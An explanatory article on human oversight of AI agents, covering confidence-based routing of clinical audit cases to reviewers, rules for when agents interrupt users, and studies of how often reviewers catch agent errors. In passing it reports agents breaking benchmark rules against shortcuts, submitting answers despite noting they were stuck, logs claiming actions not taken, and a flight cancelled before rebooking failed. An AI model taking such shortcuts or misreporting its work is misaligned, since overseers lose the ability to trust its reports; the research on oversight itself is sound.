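The cases come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by largely the same team. It applies each of 25 audit questions to 30 patients, making 750 cases, and uses anonymised records from a large academic hospital. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer it, the agent has to find the patient's normal creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function) and the time of the scan, check every later value against a clinical guideline, and rule out patients on long-term dialysis.

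A verdict can be yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. An indeterminate verdict counts as a success if it matches the reference verdict. Whether to send the case to a reviewer is a separate decision.

Language models produced nearly all the reference verdicts. Three models judged each case using the full decision rules, which the tested agents didn't have. They agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. All three disagreed on the other 11, so clinicians decided those. Clinicians also reviewed a sample of the verdicts. Two of the three models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also tested, and the reference verdicts may have favoured them. Some of the agents' apparent errors could be errors in the reference verdicts.

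Chatrath and colleagues split the cases at random into two halves of 375. They used the development half to choose each system's threshold and the held-out half to test it. Nobody reviewed the escalated cases. The calculation assumes reviewers would get 90% of them right (h = 0.9).

For a target of 76%, the threshold chosen for Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of the held-out cases to review. That is 111 cases, which leaves 264 accepted without review. The published percentages imply that 221 of the accepted cases were right, so a is 83.7%, and

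R = 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856

Reviewing the same number of cases at random would give a reliability of 79.6%, six points less than the 85.6% from routing by confidence. To reach 85.6% with random review, people would have to check about 70% of the cases. These figures set a, the accuracy on unreviewed cases, at 75.2%, because Sonnet 5 got 282 of the 375 held-out cases right across the four verdicts. Its accuracy of 72.5% comes from the development half.

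Routing helps because it sends reviewers more of the errors than random sampling would. Sonnet 5 made 93 errors on the held-out half, and 50 of them were among the 111 reviewed cases. A random sample of the same size would have contained about 28. But reviewers would not have seen the other 43 errors, so even a perfect reviewer would have left almost half in place.

### When a threshold qualifies

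The agent might have been lucky with the test cases, so Chatrath and colleagues calculate a lower confidence bound for its success rate on accepted cases. A threshold qualifies only if the reliability calculated from this bound is above the target. Sonnet 5 got 221 of 264 accepted cases right, or 83.7%, and its lower bound is about 79.5%. If the true rate were that low, the chance of getting at least 221 right would be only 5%. Using 79.5% instead of 83.7% in the formula gives a reliability of 82.6%, which is above the 76% target, so the threshold qualifies.

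On the development half, the threshold also has to beat the target by at least five percentage points, so a target of 76% requires 81%. This margin is needed because the threshold that looks best on one set of cases usually does somewhat worse on the next. Across 31 targets and 16 systems, 95% of thresholds qualified with the margin, compared with only 46% without it. The 95% includes thresholds that send every case to a person, which pass automatically whenever the assumed 90% is above the target.

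The study mainly compares Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.4. Their accuracy on the development half was almost the same, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but GPT-5.4 needed a review rate of 39.2% to qualify at 76%, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. That is a difference of 96 reviews per thousand cases. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the quality of the two agents' confidence ratings.

Better ranking probably explains part of the gap, but the agents were also less evenly matched than they appear in the comparison. On the held-out half, GPT-5.4 alone got 69.3% of cases right, almost six points less than Sonnet 5. The review rates are also higher than the target required. A lower threshold for Sonnet 5, with a review rate of 12%, would have passed on the held-out half, with a lower bound of 78.3%. But it missed the required 81% on the development half, and choosing it after seeing the test results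 would have defeated the purpose of the test. The 29.6% review rate came from a cautious procedure, and the agent may need less review.

The review rate also depends on what counts as correct. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent broke one of the benchmark's rules against shortcuts, sometimes while reaching the right verdict. Counting those runs as failures raised the review rate at 76% to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4. For agents running on two of Google's Gemini Flash models, the rate rose from about 38% to 100%.

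These results apply to new patients audited with the same 25 questions, since both halves use those questions. A different kind of audit, or a hospital with a different mix of patients, would need its own threshold. *READY or Not* describes the mix of verdicts as natural, but Chatrath and colleagues explain in the benchmark's paper that they deliberately balanced the likely verdicts when selecting patients.

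### Three ways to miss the cheapest policy

At the 76% target, 15 of the 16 systems qualified. The exception was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It had the lowest review rate, at 10.9%, and an estimated reliability of 76.2%. But because 89% of its cases were accepted without review, nearly all of that estimate depended on the agent's own results, and the lower bound was only 72.5%. Even if reviewers had got every escalated case right, the lower bound would have been 73.6%, still below the target.

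GLM-5.2 was one of the three most accurate systems on the development half, at 75.7%, but it got only 71.5% of the held-out cases right. The five-point margin didn't fully cover the drop. A 7.5-point margin would have been enough, but it would have raised the review rate to 32.0%, more than Sonnet 5 needed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values across all its cases, which left few possible thresholds. The strictest threshold that still accepted some cases sent about a third of all cases to review and fell short of 81% reliability on the development half. Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore qualify only by having every case reviewed, which saved reviewers no work. On the held-out half, that same threshold would have given an estimated reliability of 83.8%.

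Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked cases best of all 16 systems, but the nearest threshold that met the development target sent 61.9% of held-out cases to review. Its estimated reliability was 87.4%, eleven points above what the company had asked for. MiniMax-M3, which had the same accuracy and ranked cases slightly worse, qualified with a review rate of 33.9%. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets rather than at just one.

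The study's rule sends either all or none of the cases with the same stated confidence to review. A company could instead review a random share of them, which makes coarse confidence values easier to work around than these results suggest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewing the least confident third of cases and a random 36% of the rest would have been enough to reach 81% on the development half, for a total review rate of at most about 57% instead of 100%. Random selection doesn't target errors, but it allows review rates between those set by the confidence thresholds. Chatrath and colleagues did not test this variant.

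### The assumed reviewer

The study's main limitation is that it assumed the reviewers' success rate instead of measuring it. Its results change considerably with that assumption. When Chatrath and colleagues repeated the procedure with other values of h, they got these review rates:

| Assumed review success | Sonnet 5, 76% target | GPT-5.4, 76% target | Average over all systems and targets |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
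| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is 27 points if reviewers get 80% of cases right, and less than two points if they get them all right. A company with excellent reviewers might therefore choose between them on other grounds, such as price.

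The assumption also limits how reliable the whole system can be. R is a weighted average of a and h, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The agents' success rate on accepted cases stayed below 90% at every threshold, so the ceiling is 90%. Xue and colleagues say reliability tops out at the reviewer's own accuracy, but that is only true when reviewers do better than the agent does on its most confident cases. With a review rate of 41.6%, Sonnet 5 got about 87% of the accepted cases right. If reviewers got only 80% right, overall reliability at that review rate would be about 84%, and sending them every case would lower it to 80%.

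Xue and colleagues also report that every system needs full review once the target reaches about 85%. This is largely because the procedure adds a five-point margin to the target, which brings an 85% target to the 90% ceiling. On the held-out half, Sonnet 5 had a lower bound of 85.6% with a review rate of 41.6%.

To make the dependence on reviewers explicit, Chatrath and colleagues calculate a break-even review success, the lowest value of h at which a chosen threshold still qualifies. If a_low is the lower bound for accepted cases and Y is the target, then

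h_min = (Y − c·a_low) / (1 − c)

For Sonnet 5, this is (0.76 − 0.704 × 0.795) / 0.296, or 67.7%. GPT-5.4 needs 80.5%. GPT-5.6-Luna needs 89.0%, so it would fail if reviewers did just over one point worse than assumed.

Sonnet 5 had already got 61 of the 111 escalated cases right, so a reviewer who approved everything would have a success rate of 55%. To reach the break-even value, reviewers would have to fix about 14 of the 50 errors without overturning any correct verdicts. To reach the assumed 90%, they would have to fix about 39. That is demanding for people who must search a long patient record, and studies of real reviewers are needed to find out whether they can do it.

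A single value of h also doesn't account for some cases being harder than others. The agent was wrong on 45% of the cases it escalated and 16% of those it kept. If people find the same cases hard, reviewers will do worse on escalated cases than on a random sample, and a company that measures them on ordinary work will overestimate h. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that h may vary with the threshold, but they keep it constant in their calculations.

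### Better signals than stated confidence

A company can use anything it observes about a finished case to decide whether to send it to review. In the clinical study, the simplest signal to add to confidence was the verdict itself. Yes and no verdicts were right 76% of the time on the held-out half, and indeterminate verdicts only 49%. Chatrath and colleagues tried a rule that sent every indeterminate verdict to review, along with the least confident of the others. It sent an average of 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Confidence still helped to rank cases with the same verdict, so a rule that combined the two more flexibly might do better. The company would have to check such a rule again whenever the mix of cases changed, since indeterminate verdicts may be more reliable in a different mix.

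Stated confidence works much better in some settings. *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured an average AUROC of 0.85 for the confidence that agents stated at their final step, across 15 combinations of models and benchmarks. This was better than signals based on either the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words or agreement between repeated answers. If the confidence scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, then at Sonnet 5's accuracy and review rate, reviewers would receive about half of the errors with an AUROC of 0.68 and about 70% with an AUROC of 0.85.

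When tasks differ a lot in difficulty, AUROC can be high partly because a success may outrank a failure merely for being on an easier task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore also compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which shows whether the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Recognising hard cases still helps in deciding which ones people should read, but a company whose cases are all about equally difficult can't expect the AUROC measured on a benchmark of mixed difficulty.

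Other evidence on stated confidence is less favourable. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. This late overconfidence is a serious problem for routing finished cases, which depends on the agent's confidence at the end.

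Signals from inside the model may predict success better. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tested methods that predict success from a model's internal representations, the numerical states it computes while working. In all nine combinations of models and environments, one of these methods had the best AUROC and the best Brier score. The paper reports comparisons with output probabilities and with how those probabilities changed during the run, but not with stated confidence, so it's unclear whether internal signals would beat the easiest signal to collect. They also require access to the model's internals, which companies that pay to use a model over the internet usually don't have.

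Agreement between repeated answers needs no such access. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) has an agent answer the same question several times and uses questions with known answers to calculate how reliable its most frequent answer is. The guarantee applies to an agent and a type of task, not to a single case, but the level of agreement on each question could still help decide which cases to send to a reviewer. Running a clinical audit five times costs about five times as much as running it once, and this cost is included in k_m for every case, even those that nobody reviews.

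Several weak signals can also be combined. *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) trains a separate program on human judgments of whether an agent did its part of a task correctly. The program uses stated confidence, word probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and another model's scores on criteria that people wrote, and it flags doubtful results for a person. Sung and colleagues tested it on mathematical problems that GPT-4o, now an old model, had divided into steps such as adding or sorting. Longer professional tasks would need their own labelled examples, which reviewers produce as they work. Reviewers would also have to check some randomly chosen cases that the threshold would have accepted, because the program would never learn from the agent's confident mistakes if they saw only low-confidence cases.

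## When a running agent should stop and ask

An agent may already have sent a payment or deleted a file by the time a reviewer sees the finished case. Stopping the agent during the run can prevent this. Unlike scheduled checks, these stops happen only when something in the run makes them necessary. An agent should stop mainly when it may well be wrong about its next action, when the action could do serious or permanent damage, or when it lacks information that only the user has.

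### What an interruption is worth

An interruption is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the disruption it causes. Suppose an action has a 3% chance of being wrong, and a one-minute check catches 80% of errors. If an error takes 2 minutes to undo, the check saves an average of about 0.03 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.05 minutes, far less than the minute it takes. If an error takes 600 minutes to undo, the check saves an average of 14.4 minutes. The check breaks even when an error takes about 42 minutes to undo.

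Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this kind of reasoning to software assistants. His program LookOut read the e-mail a user had open, estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if not, and the program should choose the option with the highest expected value:

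EU(option) = p · u(option, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(option, unwanted)

Suppose creating an appointment saves the user 5 minutes if they want it and wastes 20 minutes if they don't. Asking first takes one minute, so it saves a net 4 minutes if the user says yes and loses 1 minute if they say no. Doing nothing neither saves nor loses time. To save the most time on average, an agent should do nothing if the chance that the user wants the appointment is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 95%, and create the appointment without asking if it is higher. If an unwanted appointment wasted 200 minutes, the agent would have to be 99.5% sure before acting without asking.

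How disruptive a question is also depends on when the agent asks it. Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer messages before they were ready to open their calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages.

### Weighing doubt against consequences

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, apply a similar rule to every tool call an agent proposes, such as a search or a bank transfer. CASEL estimates the probability p that the call is wrong and its consequence c if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then chooses between six modes, four of which appear in the main simulation. In direct mode, the call runs unchecked. In verify mode, an automatic check comes first. In sandbox mode, the agent tries the call where it can't affect the real system, and in approve mode, a person decides. The other two modes are asking the user to clarify the request and not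 acting at all. Among the four in the main simulation, CASEL picks the mode m with the lowest total cost:

J(m) = γ_m · p · c + λ · k(m) + μ · q(m)

Here γ_m is the share of errors that remain in that mode, k(m) is the computing cost, q(m) is the burden on people, and λ and μ are their respective weights. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' assumed values and the total cost for three calls, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. The consequences are 0.05 for a search, 0.4 for a reversible edit and 0.9 for a payment, with λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015. A dash means the mode is unavailable for that call.

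| Mode | Errors that remain | Computing cost | Burden on people | Search | Edit | Payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct | 100% | 0 | 0 | **0.010** | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| Verify | 42% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.054 | 0.096 |
| Sandbox | 15% | 1.6 | 0.04 | – | **0.045** | – |
| Approve | 4% | 2.2 | 0.65 | – | – | **0.061** |

A rule based only on doubt would treat all three calls the same. But CASEL can still let an irreversible action run unchecked. With these weights, it would do so for the payment if the estimated chance of error were below about 4%, so a company that wants a person to see every payment needs a separate rule.

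The evaluation is a simulation, with no real agent, tool or reviewer. Zhang and colleagues generated tasks of 20 actions each. Of the actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. They assumed values for how often actions fail, how bad the failures are and how well each mode works.

They also gave the simulated agent noisy estimates of its own failure probability and corrected them with isotonic regression, which replaces each estimate with the error rate found at similar estimates, without giving a higher estimate a lower probability. This reduced the average gap between predicted and actual error rates by 94.5%, but the Brier score by only 9.3%. As with the confidence ratings of finished cases, correcting the probabilities does little to separate right actions from wrong ones.

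The next table compares CASEL with simpler rules. Except for the first row, which has no checks, these rules had the same modes as CASEL and used the same amount of computing on average. A severe error is a failed action with a consequence of at least 0.45.

| Rule for choosing which actions to check | Tasks with a severe error | Tasks with no error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
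| No checks | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Highest chance of error | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Worst consequence | 4.4% | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Highest chance of error × consequence | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |

Taking consequences into account cut severe errors by more than half compared with considering only uncertainty. However, slightly fewer tasks were free of errors, because more small mistakes got through. CASEL's more elaborate calculation did not beat multiplying the chance of error by the consequence, but it needed fewer approvals, about 1.7 per task instead of 2.5.

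These results depend heavily on how well the checks are assumed to work. When only automatic verification was available, CASEL left severe errors in 15.5% of tasks. When Zhang and colleagues made every kind of check half as effective, CASEL's rate was 21.0%, compared with 24.3% for the rule based only on doubt, a lead of about three points instead of eight. The assumption that approval removes 96% of errors is especially generous, since it requires an almost perfect human reviewer.

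Zhang and colleagues gave each task a fixed allowance of risk, after which the agent could no longer take risky actions unchecked. With the same amount of computing, the share of tasks with severe errors rose to 11.8%, because agents that had exhausted their allowance used checks on fairly harmless actions late in the task.

### Stopping before an irreversible action

A much simpler rule is to ask for approval based on what an action could do, without estimating how likely the action is to be wrong. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft interface of the same name that uses this rule. Developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval and scrolling never does. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

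Twelve people tried the system on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Participants wanted to approve payments, e-mails and subscriptions, but six thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Their view fits the expected-value rule, because removing an unwanted item takes seconds.

Guards of this kind are useful because agents often notice a problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models did so in fewer than half. Choosing at random would give at most 25%.

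In some runs, an agent cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and told the user the rebooking had failed. A guard on cancellations would have stopped the agent even though it had not yet seen a problem. The models in these runs date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Information that only the user has

An automatic check can't supply a preference that the user never stated. In a separate simulation, Zhang and colleagues made 10% of actions depend on such missing information. Asking the user about unclear actions reduced the share of tasks with a severe error from 19.1% to 8.4%, with about two questions per task. But they assumed that a question would fix 95% of these errors, so the simulation shows only that questions help if people can answer them.

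The experiment in *Magentic-UI* used a real agent system, but language models simulated the users. The agents ran on GPT-4o and worked on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require searching the web and working with files and code. One simulated user also ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for answering each question. The other ran on o4-mini, a stronger model, and had no extra information. Both could comment on the agents' plan, help when asked, and give the final answer if the agents didn't produce one.

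| Setting | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a user who had a solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |
| With a user running on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |

The agents' questions can't explain the whole 22-percentage-point gain in accuracy. The gain is about 35 tasks, and the agents asked for help in only about 16, or one task in ten. The rest must have come from comments on the plan or from the user's own answers. Some of the gain therefore came from the user taking over the task rather than correcting the agents. The user who had the plan supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, and the plans often contained the correct answer. Even when the agents answered for themselves, the user had given the answer away in 6% of tasks.

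The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from information. The user with the plan helped more than the stronger model did, which suggests information matters. But the experiment didn't include a GPT-4o user without a plan, so we can't tell how much a second opinion from the same model would have helped. The plans also contained expertise, which is different from a fact only the user could know.

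*MemU-Bench* (2026) provides clearer evidence that missing information can be the main obstacle. Its tasks leave out details, such as the time for an alarm. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 completed 13.6% of them on its own and 39.0% when it could ask the user for rough clues. Giving it a summary of the user's history raised success to 35.6%, almost as much as asking did. An agent should check the records it already has before it interrupts someone.

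People can also help without supplying any information. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines 162 messages that a person sent to coding agents that were trying to speed up low-level graphics code. Every large improvement followed a question that either directed the agent to a different part of the system or challenged its claim to have reached a limit. None followed a message with information the agent lacked, and the agent could have made the decisive measurements at any time.

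This is a single project without a comparison group, but it points to a problem with relying on agents to ask. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished has no reason to request help. Of the 35 structured questions the agents did ask, 24 included the option to stop or accept the current result. Someone has to challenge an agent that is wrong about being finished without waiting to be asked, which is one reason to keep some scheduled checks.

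### Do agents know when to ask?

An agent can fail to ask a necessary question or bother the user with an unnecessary one. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures both errors on 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, three to five necessary pieces of information are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, a database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop has to be. A language model played the human and answered only questions about those pieces of information. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

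| Model | Type of task | Gaps never asked about | Needless questions | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86% | 45% | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 77% | 46% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 41% | 64% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 39% | 46% | 91% | 39% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 77% | 44% | 67% | 2% |
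| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 73% | 48% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 64% | 53% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 65% | 74% | 69% | 9% |

Success fell so sharply partly because an agent had to close every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps finds all four in only 14% of runs. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking, so ordinary work would show a smaller drop. Some of the questions counted as needless may have been sensible ones about details that weren't on the list of gaps.

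The GPT models mostly failed to detect that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 often did detect it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers attributed to poor alignment with the task, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

An agent that asked all its questions at the start would miss many of the gaps in its task. When Claude Opus 4.6 could not explore the database and had to rely on the task description, it asked about only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. This also limits what a person can achieve by reviewing the plan before the work starts, since many of the gaps are not yet visible.

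But agents that wait to ask may ask too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the first fault usually came much earlier.

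Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. Claude Opus 4.7 led an earlier ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, solving 27.7% of tasks. Scale Labs' newer leaderboard lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%, apparently on the same measure. The weakness that Trinh and colleagues found in early 2026 is therefore shrinking quickly, at least on tasks of this kind. However, a success rate doesn't show how many needless questions a model asked.

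Recent models still ask poorly in other settings. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users left out some of their requirements when they asked agents to find information on a computer. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of these runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. Another 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of these questions were needed, because some users had asked to review an action before the agent took it.

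An agent can ask the right question and still fail. On the information tasks, agents asked about a missing requirement 33 times but then met it only 10 times. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent should have first checked which years were available, then offered those as choices.

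*iPrefBench* (2026) separates details that an agent can infer from a user's history from those it can learn only by asking. The best agent asked for only 44.3% of the second kind. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) reduces needless questions by having the agent check each one against a record of what the user has already said. This lowered the demand on users' attention by 12.7% with little loss in performance. But in one of its settings, missed requirements were a bigger problem than excess questions, so limiting interruptions alone would not have helped.

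Training can teach an agent to notice more gaps in its instructions while asking fewer needless questions. Trinh and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one. The agent also earned a reward for the share of gaps it found. Without this second reward, a question would be worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being useful, which is a form of Horvitz's threshold. After training, the agent missed fewer gaps, asked fewer needless questions and solved more tasks on new problems. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. A company whose experts' time is expensive would need a larger penalty, so that the agent asks only when a question is more likely to be useful.

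### Predicting when people will step in

Another approach is to learn from when people interrupt an agent on their own initiative. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) records such interruptions in a dataset called CowCorpus. Twenty people at Carnegie Mellon University each completed 20 tasks with a web agent, half of them standard and half self-chosen. They could pause the agent or take over at any step. Guo and colleagues count 1,476 human steps in these 400 runs, but their averages of 1.6 per standard task and 0.9 per self-chosen task imply only about 500.

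People intervened to fix errors, to express preferences and to get the agent past obstacles such as captchas. Some discovered what they wanted only while watching. For example, participants didn't think to name a toothpaste brand until they saw the agent choosing one. An agent that only checks the instructions for gaps would miss such preferences.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups according to how often and when they intervened, and whether they handed control back:

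- Hands-off users rarely intervened.
- Hands-on users intervened often, and sometimes handed control back.
- Collaborative users made short, early interventions and then let the agent continue.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves.

These groups usefully describe the 20 participants, but such a small sample is weak evidence that people in general fall into four types. The differences between the groups still show why one rule for interruptions may not suit everyone.

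The researchers then trained models to predict, before each agent action, whether the user would intervene. They left out the hands-off group, which had no interventions to predict. Their best model, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 27B, was right on 85.3% of the 251 test steps. A rule that always predicts no intervention is also right on 85.3%, because people intervened on only 37 of those steps. The published scores imply that the model predicted 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms.

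The paper's headline improvement of 61.4 to 63.4% is a gain in percentage points over the same models before training. Those untrained models were far less accurate than a rule that never predicts an intervention. The trained model balanced missed interventions and false alarms slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the untrained commercial models. Half of the trained model's alarms were right, and whether that is good enough depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed intervention.

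Guo and colleagues also built a prediction model into a browser extension, PlowPilot, and tested it with 16 people. The extension prompted users only when the model predicted that they were likely to intervene. Its average rating across six questions, on topics such as effort and sense of control, was 36.8% higher than the earlier agent's. However, only four participants had used both versions, and they had used the earlier one first.

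The researchers attribute the improvement solely to predicting interventions, but PlowPilot also replaced a system that asked for confirmation much more often, so users may have liked being interrupted less. A fair test would compare PlowPilot with an agent that asks equally often but at random steps, and would measure task success as well as how users feel. It would also need to check for errors that users overlooked, because a model trained on people's interventions can't learn from the ones they failed to make.

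## What reviewers miss, and how to show them the work

A check only helps if the reviewer notices the error. Suppose a task has four segments, the agent gets each one wrong 20% of the time, and one wrong segment ruins the result. Without checks, the task succeeds 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If a person checks every segment and catches and fixes half of the errors, each segment ends up right 90% of the time and the task succeeds 66% of the time. If the reviewer catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the task succeeds 92% of the time. For n segments, an error rate e, and a share d of errors that reviewers catch and fix,

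system reliability = (1 − e(1 − d))^n

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that reviewers are equally good at every segment, and that they never spoil correct work. But real reviewers raise false alarms. Suppose they catch half of the errors and also object to 10% of the correct segments. Out of 100 segments, they flag 10 with errors and 8 without, and someone has to investigate all 18. If half of the false alarms lead the agent to spoil a correct segment, the success rate drops from 66% to 55%. Reviewers who catch half of the errors do more harm than good if they spoil more than one in eight correct segments.

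To reach the review success that the READY study assumed, reviewers would have to fix almost 80% of the errors sent to them. In most experiments with real people, reviewers noticed far fewer.

### Reading the agent's log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. Participants used Magentic-UI, which shows the agent's plan, every action with its reasons, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

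In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 31 completed attempts, the person and the agent together got 16 wrong, including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. In one pizza order, the log listed three added items while the cart held only two, and the participant believed the log.

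Participants called the log wordy and repetitive, which made it hard to return to a task after looking away. But some errors got through for other reasons. One participant saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Another noticed that one of the six recipes was missing and considered five good enough. The right answer to the aquarium question was also unclear, because ticket prices changed from day to day and Washington residents paid a different price.

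The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, a cited summary linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the cited summary and 15 with the specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart shows little except the process. However, each display came with its own set of tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to find. The specification also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others.

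For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full log. The specification marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant log entries and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the log alone and four with the specification added. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per answer. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the published averages.

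| | Plain log | Log with requirements and assumptions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Correct judgments overall | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy comes entirely from two fewer false alarms. People who caught an error did so about 15% faster, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference includes zero. The evidence that people became more confident in their mistakes is slightly stronger, though it comes from only 11 decisions with each interface.

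The design of the checklist may explain some of this misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand and based it on the agent's account, so a requirement got a green check mark whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A checklist based on independent evidence might work better, but this study didn't test one.

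A detection rate of 13 in 24, or about 54%, would raise the success rate in the four-segment example from 41% to 68% if reviewers also fixed everything they caught. These reviewers spent almost four minutes on each answer and knew their job was to judge it, so people who glance at an agent's work between other tasks may well catch less.

### Showing what an action would lead to

An action can look harmless by itself to a reviewer who has to approve it before it happens. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine. To see the problem, the reviewer needs to know the original instruction and where the file's contents came from.

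Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens on requests like this. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each participant decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The first screen showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but summed up in one statement what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. It linked this statement to the steps that supported it and left the verdict to the reviewer.

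| Screen | Violations caught | Legitimate requests refused | Median time | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With instruction and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
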